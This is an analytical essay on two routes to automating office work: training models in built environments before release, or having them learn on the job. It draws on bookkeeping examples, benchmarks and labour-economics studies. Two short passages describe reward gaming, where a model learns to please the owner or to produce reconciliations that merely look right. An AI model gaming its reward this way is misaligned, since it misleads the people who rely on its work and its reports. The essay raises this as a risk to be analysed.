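# Learning on the job or training in built environments: two routes to automating work

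## The two routes to automating work

AI developers sell models that do office work such as writing software, drafting contracts and keeping accounts. A model learns nearly everything it will know before its release, first from a vast body of text and then from large numbers of artificial tasks. Once in use, it retains little from one day's work for a customer to the next. Human employees arrive with a general education and learn much of the job by doing it. Researchers, developers and commentators disagree about whether AI must also learn on the job before it can take over whole jobs, or whether enough practice before release will suffice.

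Bookkeeping is a useful example. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, counts about 1.6 million such jobs in 2024, with median pay of $49,210 a year. Clerks record transactions, reconcile figures and produce reports. They need no degree and typically learn on the job, for example by working with an experienced clerk. Suppose a clerk joins a building firm with a dozen employees. She already knows what a debit is, but not that one supplier tends to bill twice, that the owner wants to see every large payment before it goes out, or that her predecessor filed van repairs under the wrong account until last March. This kind of knowledge about a particular employer, including its people, tools, habits, history and standards, is organizational context.

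### How developers make a model and put it to work

A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. The model learns roughly what a textbook would teach about bookkeeping.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, and training changes its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The tasks are set in training environments, which are artificial workplaces with tools, a goal and a way of scoring. An environment for bookkeeping might contain a copy of accounting software, a folder of invoices and bank statements, and an instruction to close the December books. One complete attempt, from start to score, is called a rollout. The program, rubric or judge that scores it is called the verifier.

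The test described in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* shows what such a workplace contains. Accountants built ten simulated companies for it, each frozen at the end of a month. One is a Philadelphia law firm with 90 files, including payroll registers and bank statements. The model must reconcile the costs that the firm advanced to its clients. A second model then checks the answer against 24 criteria, such as whether it reports the closing balance of one account as $0.00. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-written tasks, keeps these tasks private so that nobody can train on them, but a training environment has the same parts.

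In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies selling training environments. A mock website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Professionals in each field write the tasks and the rubrics. The buyer pays once and can reuse the environment for later models.

Then the developer releases the model, and its weights normally stay fixed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix". From then on, the model works with whatever is in its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. It can still adapt through in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged. If the building firm's owner explains at ten o'clock where van repairs belong, the model can file them correctly at eleven. A new session starts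 without that correction unless software has saved it.

The models in this dispute are strong. In September, Mercor (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of a set of professional-services tasks on all four attempts. Accounting is harder. The best model on Mercor's accounting leaderboard meets 71.5% of the grading criteria, but even the top models complete only a small share of the tasks without error on the first try. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes the July 2026 launch, which used 160 tasks. The leaderboard now uses 100, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 56.4% of criteria, at about $32 a run, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts.

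A bookkeeper's mistakes also carry over into later months. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes a 2025 experiment in which the start-up Penrose Labs had models keep a real software company's books over a year of data. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Errors then compounded until the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

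### Four places to keep knowledge of a job

**Training the weights before release** gives every customer knowledge that lasts as long as the model does. It is expensive because RL has poor sample efficiency, meaning that the model improves little from a given amount of experience. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (a different Patel from the SemiAnalysis analyst) puts RL's efficiency at a millionth of a human's. That number is rough, but few would dispute that RL is less efficient. The developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. This route suits double-entry bookkeeping and the common accounting programs. It doesn't help with the supplier who bills twice, because the developer doesn't know about him.

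**The context window.** A model can learn from a single correction in its context window, but the memory required grows with every word. Patel gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which stores about 320 kilobytes for each token (a word or part of a word) in its context. That is 35 million times the 0.075 bits its weights store for each token of training text. At that rate, a context of a million tokens would take up some 320 gigabytes for a single user, though newer designs compress it. Several developers offer windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. The window's contents last for the session. When the window fills up, the software typically replaces older material with a summary, which loses details.

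**Stored notes.** An agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) can save facts, procedures and past cases in files outside the model, and software later puts the relevant ones back into the context window. The notes last until someone deletes them and need no training. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes one such system, calls this "zero retraining cost". Much of the research has moved from the inside of the model to the layer of memory, skills and tools around it, according to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026). The weak point is using the notes, because someone or something has to write the right one, find it again and judge whether it applies. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives a small example in which the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note about an apple where it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it.

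A model's weights can be trained further after release, on what the model encounters at work. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it is trained on something new. One common remedy, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. These take up no more memory than a short phone video, Transformer reports. The method handles small adjustments better than large new skills. What the model learns persists until later training overwrites it. However, someone has to pay for the training, keep a separate version for each customer whose lessons should stay private, and retest the model, because earlier safety results may not hold for the new weights.

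Someone also has to decide what the new training should aim at. Reinforcement fine-tuning is further RL on an existing model, using one customer's tasks and scoring rules. A deployment reward comes from real use, such as a rating, an accepted edit or a completed sale. Any such signal creates a risk of reward gaming, which is scoring well on the signal without doing what it was meant to measure. For example, a bookkeeping model rewarded for the owner's approval may drift toward reports that please the owner. On-policy self-distillation needs no score. It trains a model to make the same predictions without some context as it makes with it, so that the lessons of a long session can pass into the weights.

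*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents in 89 professional roles, puts learning after release into one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the agent keeps outside them, e for its experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into a change. An agent with fixed weights can change only s. The paper uses "continual learning" for a change to either θ or s. On-the-job learning is any lasting improvement that a model draws from its work after release, by any means. Continual learning, in the narrower sense, repeatedly changes the weights without losing earlier abilities.

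### The case for each route

The argument for on-the-job learning is that much of what makes the bookkeeper useful after a year exists only inside the building firm. She learned it in small amounts, mostly from events that happened once. A developer cannot put it into an environment without knowing it, and could not replay those events anyway, because no one can send a thousand copies of a model to spend the same year with the same suppliers and see which way of chasing late payments keeps their goodwill. So the model has to learn at work, from a few real events. Patel, who holds that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, adds that labs are wasting a chance to learn from use. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing goes to serving users, and at present it does little to improve the model. Behdin and colleagues also argue that conditions keep changing after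 release, so the best deployed agents never stop adapting.

Those who favor environments can grant that training is wasteful, because it happens only once. The building firm needs a model that adapts quickly within a session, and varied practice may teach that. A model that has closed the books of a thousand invented companies has met duplicate invoices, missing receipts and eccentric account names, and has had reason to check earlier months before posting anything, so the building firm is one more case of familiar work. Some evidence supports this kind of transfer. *Corecraft* trained the model GLM 4.6 in a single simulated customer-support company, and its pass rate on tasks it had not seen rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also gained 4.5% and 7.4% on two outside tests, though both (calling software tools and serving retail customers) closely resemble the training task. Bookkeeping resembles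 it less. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, expects broad generalization to take far more practice, and its *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* refers to tens of thousands of years of task experience.

An economic argument on the same side is that teaching a skill once would be cheaper than having a model learn it at each firm, even if the model could. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but replies that people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. The disagreement is partly about that proportion, which nobody in this exchange has measured.

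Several people hold views between these two. Patel expects RL to produce an agent just competent enough to start real work, after which experience on the job becomes the main source of improvement. On this view, the environments teach the model how to be a good new hire. Others think a long enough context window makes weight changes unnecessary. In a piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel sums up their argument that if new employees take six months to become productive, a model might simply hold those six months in its context. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said only that some evidence suggests continual learning is less difficult than it seems. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects more ordinary methods to achieve much of the same result. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he points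 out that a chatbot that can look up past corrections may avoid repeating a mistake even though its weights haven't changed.

### Three questions that people run together

**Is on-the-job learning needed at all?** Mercor's accounting results give some support to the skeptics. Roughly seven in ten failures by the top three models at the July launch were failures of reasoning. A model would spot a discrepancy early on and then leave it out of the final journal entry, a mistake that knowledge of the firm would not have prevented. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had similarly argued in a June 2025 comment on Patel's essay of that month that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was holding AI back on most useful tasks. But the accounting test cannot settle the question. Everything a model needs is somewhere in the files, and each task starts afresh, so no task depends on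 a rule that only the owner knows.

Someone can think on-the-job learning is essential without thinking it must change the model's weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. In one part, the model worked through tool use, then questions about company finances, then biology. A method that only rewrites the model's instructions raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. A form of self-distillation, which does change the weights, was the only method to end at or above its starting level in all three subjects. However, when the difficulty came from the consequences of the model's own earlier actions, a written playbook and ordinary weight training both beat the untrained model. Whether the weights must change seems to depend on what is new in the work, and a bookkeeper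 deals with every kind of change, including new software, a new tax rate and the after-effects of her own entries. Qwen3-8B is far weaker than the models firms now use, and stronger models handle notes better, so the experiment is better evidence of a trade-off between methods than of a limit on what notes can do.

Changing the weights may not be enough either. A developer could retrain its model every month on its customers' sessions, but *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that this improves the model's general knowledge of the world without teaching it the current state of any one workplace. Our bookkeeping model would get better at handling invoices in general but still not know which of the building firm's invoices are unpaid.

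Forecasts of when AI will learn on the job differ partly because they refer to different achievements. Writing on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) in June, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, answered that his even-odds date was the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up the research. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel could have accepted a weaker version of that prediction, since he also wrote for the podcast that labs would probably soon release something called continual learning, but that human-level learning would take another five to ten years.

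As of October 2026, agents that keep notes and have fixed weights still fall well short of the human level. *Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on ladders of five assignments in the same job, where later assignments draw on what the agent learned in earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the ladders, even with feedback and a second try. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, so the shortfall reflects both the difficulty of the assignments and failure to learn, and the overall score does not separate the two.

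## Patel's video editor: the argument for learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel's case for on-the-job learning grew out of producing his interview podcast. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to make automatic transcripts readable and find passages worth posting as clips. He also sometimes drafted an essay with a model, paragraph by paragraph. These tasks are short and self-contained, and they use language as both input and output, so they should suit a language model about as well as any work does. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel rated the models five out of ten and explained why he still paid people.

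Patel's video editors became very good without anyone building a training environment for each part of their work. They noticed small things for themselves, thought hard about what the audience liked and what excited Patel, and changed how they worked. A model can learn in a similar way within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its early suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph and shows it to the model, the next suggestion can be good. The model loses that feel for his style when the session ends.

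His argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they get better at it, and less because of raw intelligence.
2. Much of what they learn concerns one employer, so a developer cannot teach it before release.
3. After release, the customer cannot teach it either. Written instructions carry too little, the lessons of a session disappear, and RL fine-tuning needs a purpose-built environment for each subtask.
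4. Therefore models that learn as those of 2025 did will take over many tasks but few whole jobs, however much data developers collect.

Patel spelled out the point about single employers only in December, but the argument in his June essay depends on it. Without that point, the argument doesn't rule out a developer collecting the missing lessons and training a model on them. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, thought developers could do this. Bricken had told Patel that even if AI progress stalled, data on white-collar tasks was easy enough to collect that we should expect those tasks to be automated within five years. Patel answered that under a total stall, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, but neither man derived his figure from anything.

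Patel supports the claim that written instructions convey too little with an analogy to teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt and is sent away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. No set of notes, however polished, will produce a saxophonist this way. Patel had seen a milder version of the problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It would often undo an optimization that he and the model had worked hard for, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it. He still used the analogy in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, where he argued that agents limited to writing themselves notes cannot do whole jobs as well as people.

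The analogy works for skills that are hard to describe. Some of the bookkeeper's knowledge is like that, such as how hard she can press a late-paying customer before he takes offense. But a one-line note can cover the supplier who bills twice. Also, the students in Patel's story have never played the instrument, while a released model has already had a lot of practice. The model is more like a professional saxophonist sitting in with an unfamiliar band, who would get a lot of help from a page of the last player's notes. Patel's example of choosing clips for a particular audience is a matter of taste, which is the part of office work where notes help least.

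Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would, after six months on the job, understand his preferences, the channel and the audience as deeply and usefully as a human editor would in that time. He saw no obvious way to fit such learning into current models, but he thought seven years was a long time, since the first GPT model had only just come out seven years earlier. He set an earlier date, 2028, for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email, which he thought a model could do without learning the way an employee does.

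### The dilemma of December 2025

Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used the argument to criticize AI developers, citing the companies that build environments to teach models web browsing or financial modeling in Excel. He wrote that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this training is pointless, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. By AGI he meant something like the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. People don't have to rehearse every program they may one day use, so a model that has to do so lacks something people have.

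Patel's best example came from a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought each was right about the part of the problem they could see. One can train a classifier to recognize macrophages on one laboratory's slides, but it isn't worth building a separate training pipeline for each of the laboratory's small tasks. The biologist's employer needs someone who can be told "no, that one's just debris" and do better on the next slide.

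The dilemma has a weak point, which is the claim that good learning on the job would make advance training pointless. Suppose it costs F to train a skill into a model once, and c to have the model learn it at each of n firms. Then training in advance is cheaper whenever

F < n × c

and this is true even if the model learns as well as any person. Take the $20,000 that a mock website often costs, and leave computing aside. If each firm would otherwise lose $20 while the model found its way around the real site, the environment pays for itself after a thousand firms. For the macrophages on one laboratory's slides, n is 1.

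Patel concedes this for common tools, but thinks most of a job is more like the macrophage example. He says workers do a hundred things a day that take judgment and local knowledge, and that these change from day to day even for the same person. He may well be right, but his argument then rests on how much of work is local, not on the dilemma. The developers' spending can't settle that question, because they would buy training in the shared skills either way.

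Patel could have given a better answer based on his expectation that copies of a learning model will be able to merge what they have learned. The first copy to master an accounting program could pass the skill on to all the others, so the lesson would cost c once instead of n times. Training in advance would then avoid little except some clumsiness in the first few weeks. But customers would have to let their sessions feed a shared model. Merging many customers' versions may also be harder than updating one of them, as Patel acknowledged for the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026.

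He also treats the spending as a clue to what developers believe. He argues that automating a leading AI researcher doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so a lab that pays for such lessons must expect its models to keep generalizing poorly. That inference is too strong. A lab has to sell models this year, and one that expected a human-like learner in 2028 would still buy spreadsheet training in 2025 if customers wanted the skill in 2026. The spending shows only that the labs do not have such a learner yet.

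The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that training in environments produces a model that can learn on the job. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why anyone builds environments for particular programs if models are going to learn on the fly. Amodei said that his company does not aim to cover every skill. He compared RL with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of fiction and generalized badly to other kinds of text, whereas GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web text and began to generalize. He expects the same from RL as the range of tasks widens. If he is right, a lab can spend heavily on environments and still believe that general automation is near. The analogy is suggestive, but the transfer that *Corecraft* measured from its one simulated company was modest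 and mostly limited to similar tasks.

Some people who expect rapid progress concede that today's models learn poorly. They plan to train an AI researcher with these clumsy methods and let a million copies of it discover a better way to learn. Patel compared this to the joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. But researchers can work out how to build an ability they lack, and much of AI research consists of experiments with measurable results, the kind of work RL trains best. Patel has since reversed his view on the timing, largely because of the prospect of automated AI research.

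### Is the difference one of degree?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* answers the June essay nearly paragraph by paragraph and reprints other people's replies. In the most careful of these, Ryan Greenblatt agrees with much of the essay but disputes its claim that RL fine-tuning is unlike human learning. He guesses that people at work mostly notice that something has gone well or badly and then adjust, with the brain doing something similar to an RL update. They hear how it went from a colleague or judge the result themselves, and a model could learn from the same signals.

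At present a model would learn worse on the job, for two reasons. It is less sample-efficient, meaning it needs more examples to learn the same thing. It is also worse at checking its own work, because its checks have to stay accurate even as it is trained to pass them. A bookkeeping model that approves its own reconciliations and then trains on the approvals may learn to write reconciliations that merely look right. Greenblatt considers both gaps a matter of degree and says they are narrowing.

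A weekly show gives an editor 26 episodes in six months, and a person can learn a good deal from them. If a model needs thousands of scored attempts, one employer cannot supply them, and for that employer a shortage of data is as much an obstacle as a difference in kind. Greenblatt nevertheless thought that simple fine-tuning with a little RL would work for Patel's transcripts and clips. He thought a model could even run the process itself, and that the only problem was that nobody had turned it into an easy product. This would be cheap to test, but neither Greenblatt nor Patel reports having tried it.

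Greenblatt's larger point is that human-like learning may come after mass automation. He estimates that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10²³ operations of computation, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ before long, equal to about 3,300 lifetimes each. A model that learned as efficiently as the best human learners, and needed no more computation than a brain to do it, would be vastly superhuman after one such run. So a model that only equals people at office work will probably be a worse learner than they are. It will make up the difference with more data, large numbers of environments, and lessons learned once and shared with every copy. This is a serious problem for Patel's argument, because he infers how a machine must become good at a job from how people do.

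Greenblatt gave programming as an example of work held back by something other than a lack of on-the-job learning. In mid-2025, models working alone could not match three hours of a human programmer's work, usually because they got confused or handled long tasks badly. That limit has since receded. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code. If Greenblatt was right about the order in which these limits matter, missing knowledge of the workplace should cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

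Mowshowitz himself was blunter and called Patel's essay-writing trouble a "Skill Issue", meaning the fault lay with the user. If a few rewritten paragraphs can teach a model Patel's style, Patel can save good examples and put them in the context window at the start of every session. If Claude Code forgets why an optimization is there, a comment in the code can explain it, which is how human programmers handle the same problem. In the saxophone analogy, a model's user can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as he likes, with millions of words of notes and any tools she asks for. Mowshowitz was confident that, given time, he could program a robot to play the saxophone essentially perfectly.

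The robot is a stronger reply than it first seems, because notes do not have to be prose. An agent that has worked out how to close the books at the building firm can save the procedure as a program, which will run the same way next month whether or not anyone understands why it works. The saved examples are a weaker reply, because Patel has to notice each lesson and choose the examples himself, which leaves him with part of the job. His editors found out for themselves what worked, and that was a large part of what he paid them for.

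Mowshowitz also objected to the comparison with people, who are expensive to train. Many employees bring their firm no net profit for years, and an American doctor spends four years in medical school and four in residency after college. If a company spent a comparable sum on a specialized model, with tools built around it and instructions to pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, the result might be very different from Patel's five out of ten. In mid-2025 hardly anyone had reason to spend that much, because a better general model would arrive in a few months. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet against both of Patel's dates because he expected each ability sooner. He also considered Patel an exceptional performer whose work is probably harder to automate than most, since most white-collar hours go to much less bespoke tasks. Another commenter, Matt Reardon, accused Patel of "thinking work you're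 personally close to is harder-than-average to automate".

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), Nathan Lambert objected to judging language models by how closely they resemble people. Developers, he wrote, are no longer trying to build a bird, but to get from the Wright brothers' aircraft to the Boeing 737 as fast as they can. Language models reason, though not as people do, and he thought they would also come to learn continually in a way that people don't. He expected further scaling to yield something indistinguishable from human learning "for free", and called the search for a special algorithm a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts clever people from more useful work.

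Lambert is partly answering a different question from Patel, who asks when he can stop hiring an editor. Lambert asks whether the lack of continual learning will hold back AI progress, and he would rather see AI augment human labor than replace it. AI could become enormously useful by his standard without replacing any of Patel's editors.

The two disagree about scaling. Lambert thought that the way models pick up context would start to "appear magical" with the models of the following 18 months. That period is now mostly over, and the results of *Continual Learning Exam* do not appear magical. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the answer without overwriting what it knew. It is not obvious that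 making models larger would give them all of these abilities. Lambert would prefer that companies not offer continual learning to the public at all, because he distrusts a rapid, personalized feedback loop to a company's AI.

### Would firms already be using a capable model?

If models could do office work as well as people, we would expect companies everywhere to use them for it. In December 2025, outside programming, they mostly did not. Patel rejects the common explanation that every technology takes time to spread, calling it "cope", an excuse for abilities that the models lack. He argues that an AI worker with human abilities should be easier to take on than a human one, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a stranger is also risky, whereas a firm could run another copy of a model it had already vetted. He quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher,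 who says that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy immediately, and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do.

The history of electric motors gives Patel's opponents some support. Motors took about fifty years to transform factories, partly because owners had to redesign the whole building around many small motors in place of one central shaft. The steam engine is a weaker example of slow adoption. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, a 2024 essay, starts with the engine that Thomas Newcomen built in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, and two centuries later farmers still plowed with horses. But most of the causes given in the essay are faults of the engine, which was heavy, wasted fuel and at first could not turn a wheel smoothly. These are missing capabilities, so the example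 supports Patel more than his opponents.

A commenter on that essay distinguished a tool that people must learn to use from a substitute for the people. Artists may take decades to absorb new software, but the commenter, who had been negotiating with artists over decorative initials for a website, gave up on them the night image models became good enough. Byrnes's immigrant is also a substitute, who looks for openings without waiting for an employer to redesign anything. Another commenter doubted that the median immigrant is absorbed so quickly, but Byrnes's comparison is with highly skilled immigrants.

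Amodei's evidence is more direct. He told Patel that Claude Code is easy to set up and that programmers at large companies have as much reason to use it as those at start-ups, yet large companies adopt it many months later. Their lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to explain the expense to managers and plan the introduction for perhaps 3,000 developers. Both kinds of company get the same product, so its abilities cannot explain the delay. This refutes the strong claim that slow adoption is only an excuse. But Amodei was describing a lag of months for a tool, and he agreed that AGI had not arrived. He thought that even after it did, trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two to follow, or at most five. Patel was willing to grant "a slight slowdown".

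Patel's other evidence is the labs' low revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the labs' revenue in late 2025 four orders of magnitude lower. Either slow purchasing or missing abilities would produce such a gap, so we can't infer the cause from its size. The gap was also closing quickly. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

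Small firms are a better place to look, because they have few of the obstacles on Amodei's list. The building firm has no compliance department, and its owner could replace the bookkeeper next week if a model did the work as well. Patel's podcast is also a small firm, and he wanted the tools badly enough to spend a hundred hours on them. In February 2026 he told Amodei that models might now do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips, but that he still hired people for such work, and legal review cannot be the reason. However, his rough score had risen from five to seven in eight months through new releases, without the models learning anything lasting from him. An editor that scored nine on its first day might not need the six months.

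## Surgeons, analysts and programmers: what knowing one organization is worth

Patel's claim about the value of context is similar to one economists have studied since the 1960s, when Gary Becker distinguished general skills from firm-specific ones. A general skill, such as double-entry bookkeeping, makes a worker about equally productive at many employers, while a firm-specific skill makes her more productive at her current employer than elsewhere. For example, a bookkeeper's knowledge of which supplier bills twice is of little use to a firm that doesn't buy from that supplier.

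In the 1960s the philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the name tacit knowledge to what people know but can't put into words. He summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't teach a stranger to do it by describing the face.

Some firm-specific knowledge can be written down, such as the building firm's rule about van repairs. An experienced clerk's sense that a column of figures looks wrong is tacit, but she could use it at any firm, and a model might acquire it by practicing on invented companies. On-the-job learning is hardest to replace where knowledge is both firm-specific and tacit, so Patel's claim depends on how much firm-specific skill is worth and how much of it anyone could write down.

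### Surgeons with two hospitals

Firm-specific skill is hard to measure because people who change employers also grow older and more experienced, and often have a reason for leaving. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, avoided much of this problem by studying heart surgeons who worked at several hospitals in the same months. These surgeons brought the same training to each hospital but worked with that hospital's own nurses and technicians.

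The working-paper version, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. In simplified form, the main equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bH + cO + controls

Here p is the probability that a patient dies in the hospital. H is the number of bypass operations the surgeon performed at that hospital in the previous quarter, and O is the number performed elsewhere. The controls include the patient's age and illnesses. If a surgeon's skill were fully portable, b and c would be equal.

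Huckman and Pisano estimated b at −0.0111 and c at −0.0007. So ten more operations at the same hospital are associated with about 10% lower odds of death, and ten more at other hospitals with less than 1%. The difference between b and c is significant at the 3% level. For a patient with average characteristics, the model predicts a 1.8% risk of death. If we extrapolate to a surgeon with no operations at that hospital in the previous quarter, the risk rises to about 2.6%, which is a large difference among people who have spent up to eleven years in medical school and hospital training.

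However, the estimate for operations elsewhere is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about −0.010, nearly as large as b. Hospitals may also send more patients to surgeons who already do well there, and using the previous quarter's volume only reduces that problem. The result would support Patel only if surgeons learned to work with a particular team, and Huckman and Pisano acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this happened or the surgeons simply suited the team from the first day.

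Some of the advantage may come from influence and trust rather than skill. A surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business can ask for its best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano added the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a rough measure of influence, b shrank by about a fifth. It remained statistically significant, but the difference between b and c did not. Similarly, the bookkeeper is more useful after a year partly because the owner now trusts her with the bank login. A model with a perfect memory of the firm would still need someone to give it the login.

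Popular accounts have exaggerated the result. A Learning Day's *Coronary by-pass surgery success*, which retells it from Adam Grant's *Give and Take*, claims that a surgeon becomes as unsafe as any other the moment he moves. The study compares fully trained surgeons with different amounts of recent practice at a hospital, so it cannot show that their general training is worthless. Huckman and Pisano also calculated that if an average surgeon who split his work 60/40 between two hospitals moved all of it to his main one, his patients' death rate would fall from 3.00% to 2.68%, taking him from the 50th to the 43rd percentile. If every such surgeon in the state did the same, there would be about 12 fewer deaths a year, out of 598.

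The tiny value of c is weak evidence against training environments, even though practice elsewhere seems to add nothing. These surgeons had already done hundreds of operations, and a few more in another hospital may teach them little. The study doesn't show how much varied practice helps a beginner, or a model that still makes beginners' mistakes.

### Analysts who change firms, and what wages show

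Stock analysts write reports on companies for investors, and the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranks them each year based on their clients' votes. In a study published in 2008, Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda followed more than a thousand ranked analysts between 1988 and 1996. Those who changed employers did worse immediately, and on average their performance had not recovered five years later.

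Analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years, which is perhaps the closest this research comes to measuring how long it takes to learn a new workplace. Analysts who moved to a better firm, or took their teams with them, showed no significant decline. Much of the others' decline therefore came from losing good colleagues and resources. The rankings are also an imperfect measure, because clients may vote partly for a bank's sales staff, and an analyst may get the best offers just after an unusually good year.

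If context makes people much more valuable, we might also expect their pay to rise the longer they stay. This is hard to measure because people who have been in a job for ten years also have more general experience, and have often stayed because the job suited them. To address this, Robert Topel looked in 1991 at the raises of people who stayed with their employer. A year's raise reflects both a year of general experience and a year with that employer, so he estimated the value of general experience from the starting pay of people with different amounts of it, and subtracted that. He found that ten years with one employer raised the typical American man's wage by more than 25%.

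Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko had found a much smaller effect in 1987. They compared each worker's time in a job with his own average for that job, so that good matches, which tend to last, would not inflate the result. Altonji and Nicolas Williams reexamined both methods in 2005 and put the effect at about 11% for ten years. Even Topel's figure is only a little over 2% a year, which seems to fit poorly with the idea that context is the main thing an experienced worker offers.

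But Becker's theory explains why wages can leave out much of the value of knowing a firm. Suppose the bookkeeper's general skills are worth $50,000 a year to any firm, and what she knows about the building firm is worth another $20,000 there. Other employers will offer her $50,000. The owner can keep her by paying anything above that, and he gains as long as he pays less than $70,000. If they split the difference, she earns $60,000. Knowing the firm then raises her pay by 20%, although it makes her 40% more productive there.

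Wages can also overstate how much workers' output grows with seniority. Edward Lazear pointed out in 1979 that an employer may promise higher pay later in a career to discourage shirking, so pay can rise even when output doesn't. Someone deciding whether a model could replace the bookkeeper needs to know what she produces. Death rates among the surgeons' patients are better evidence of that kind than salaries, because they measure the results of the work.

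These studies compare people who know a workplace well with people who know it less well or will soon know it well. None includes a worker who has to learn the workplace again every day, as a model without lasting memory would. The model's lack of context could therefore hurt its performance more than these studies found in people.

### Programmers in their own code

In early 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran a trial to measure whether AI tools speed up developers who already know a project well. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their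 time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%.

METR thought the developers' familiarity with their projects had probably contributed to the slowdown, along with unwritten knowledge about the code that the models lacked. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers already knew well. This fits Patel's view, but also other explanations. Someone who knows which line to change has little to gain from any assistant, and the models of that time were unreliable. A group of newcomers to the same projects would have helped to separate these causes, but the trial had none.

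METR started a larger follow-up later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR suspected that the true gains were larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and others did not submit the tasks they most wanted to use it for. The models had not learned about these projects on the job in the meantime, so if the estimate for the returning developers is even roughly right, better models and tools were enough to overcome the handicap.

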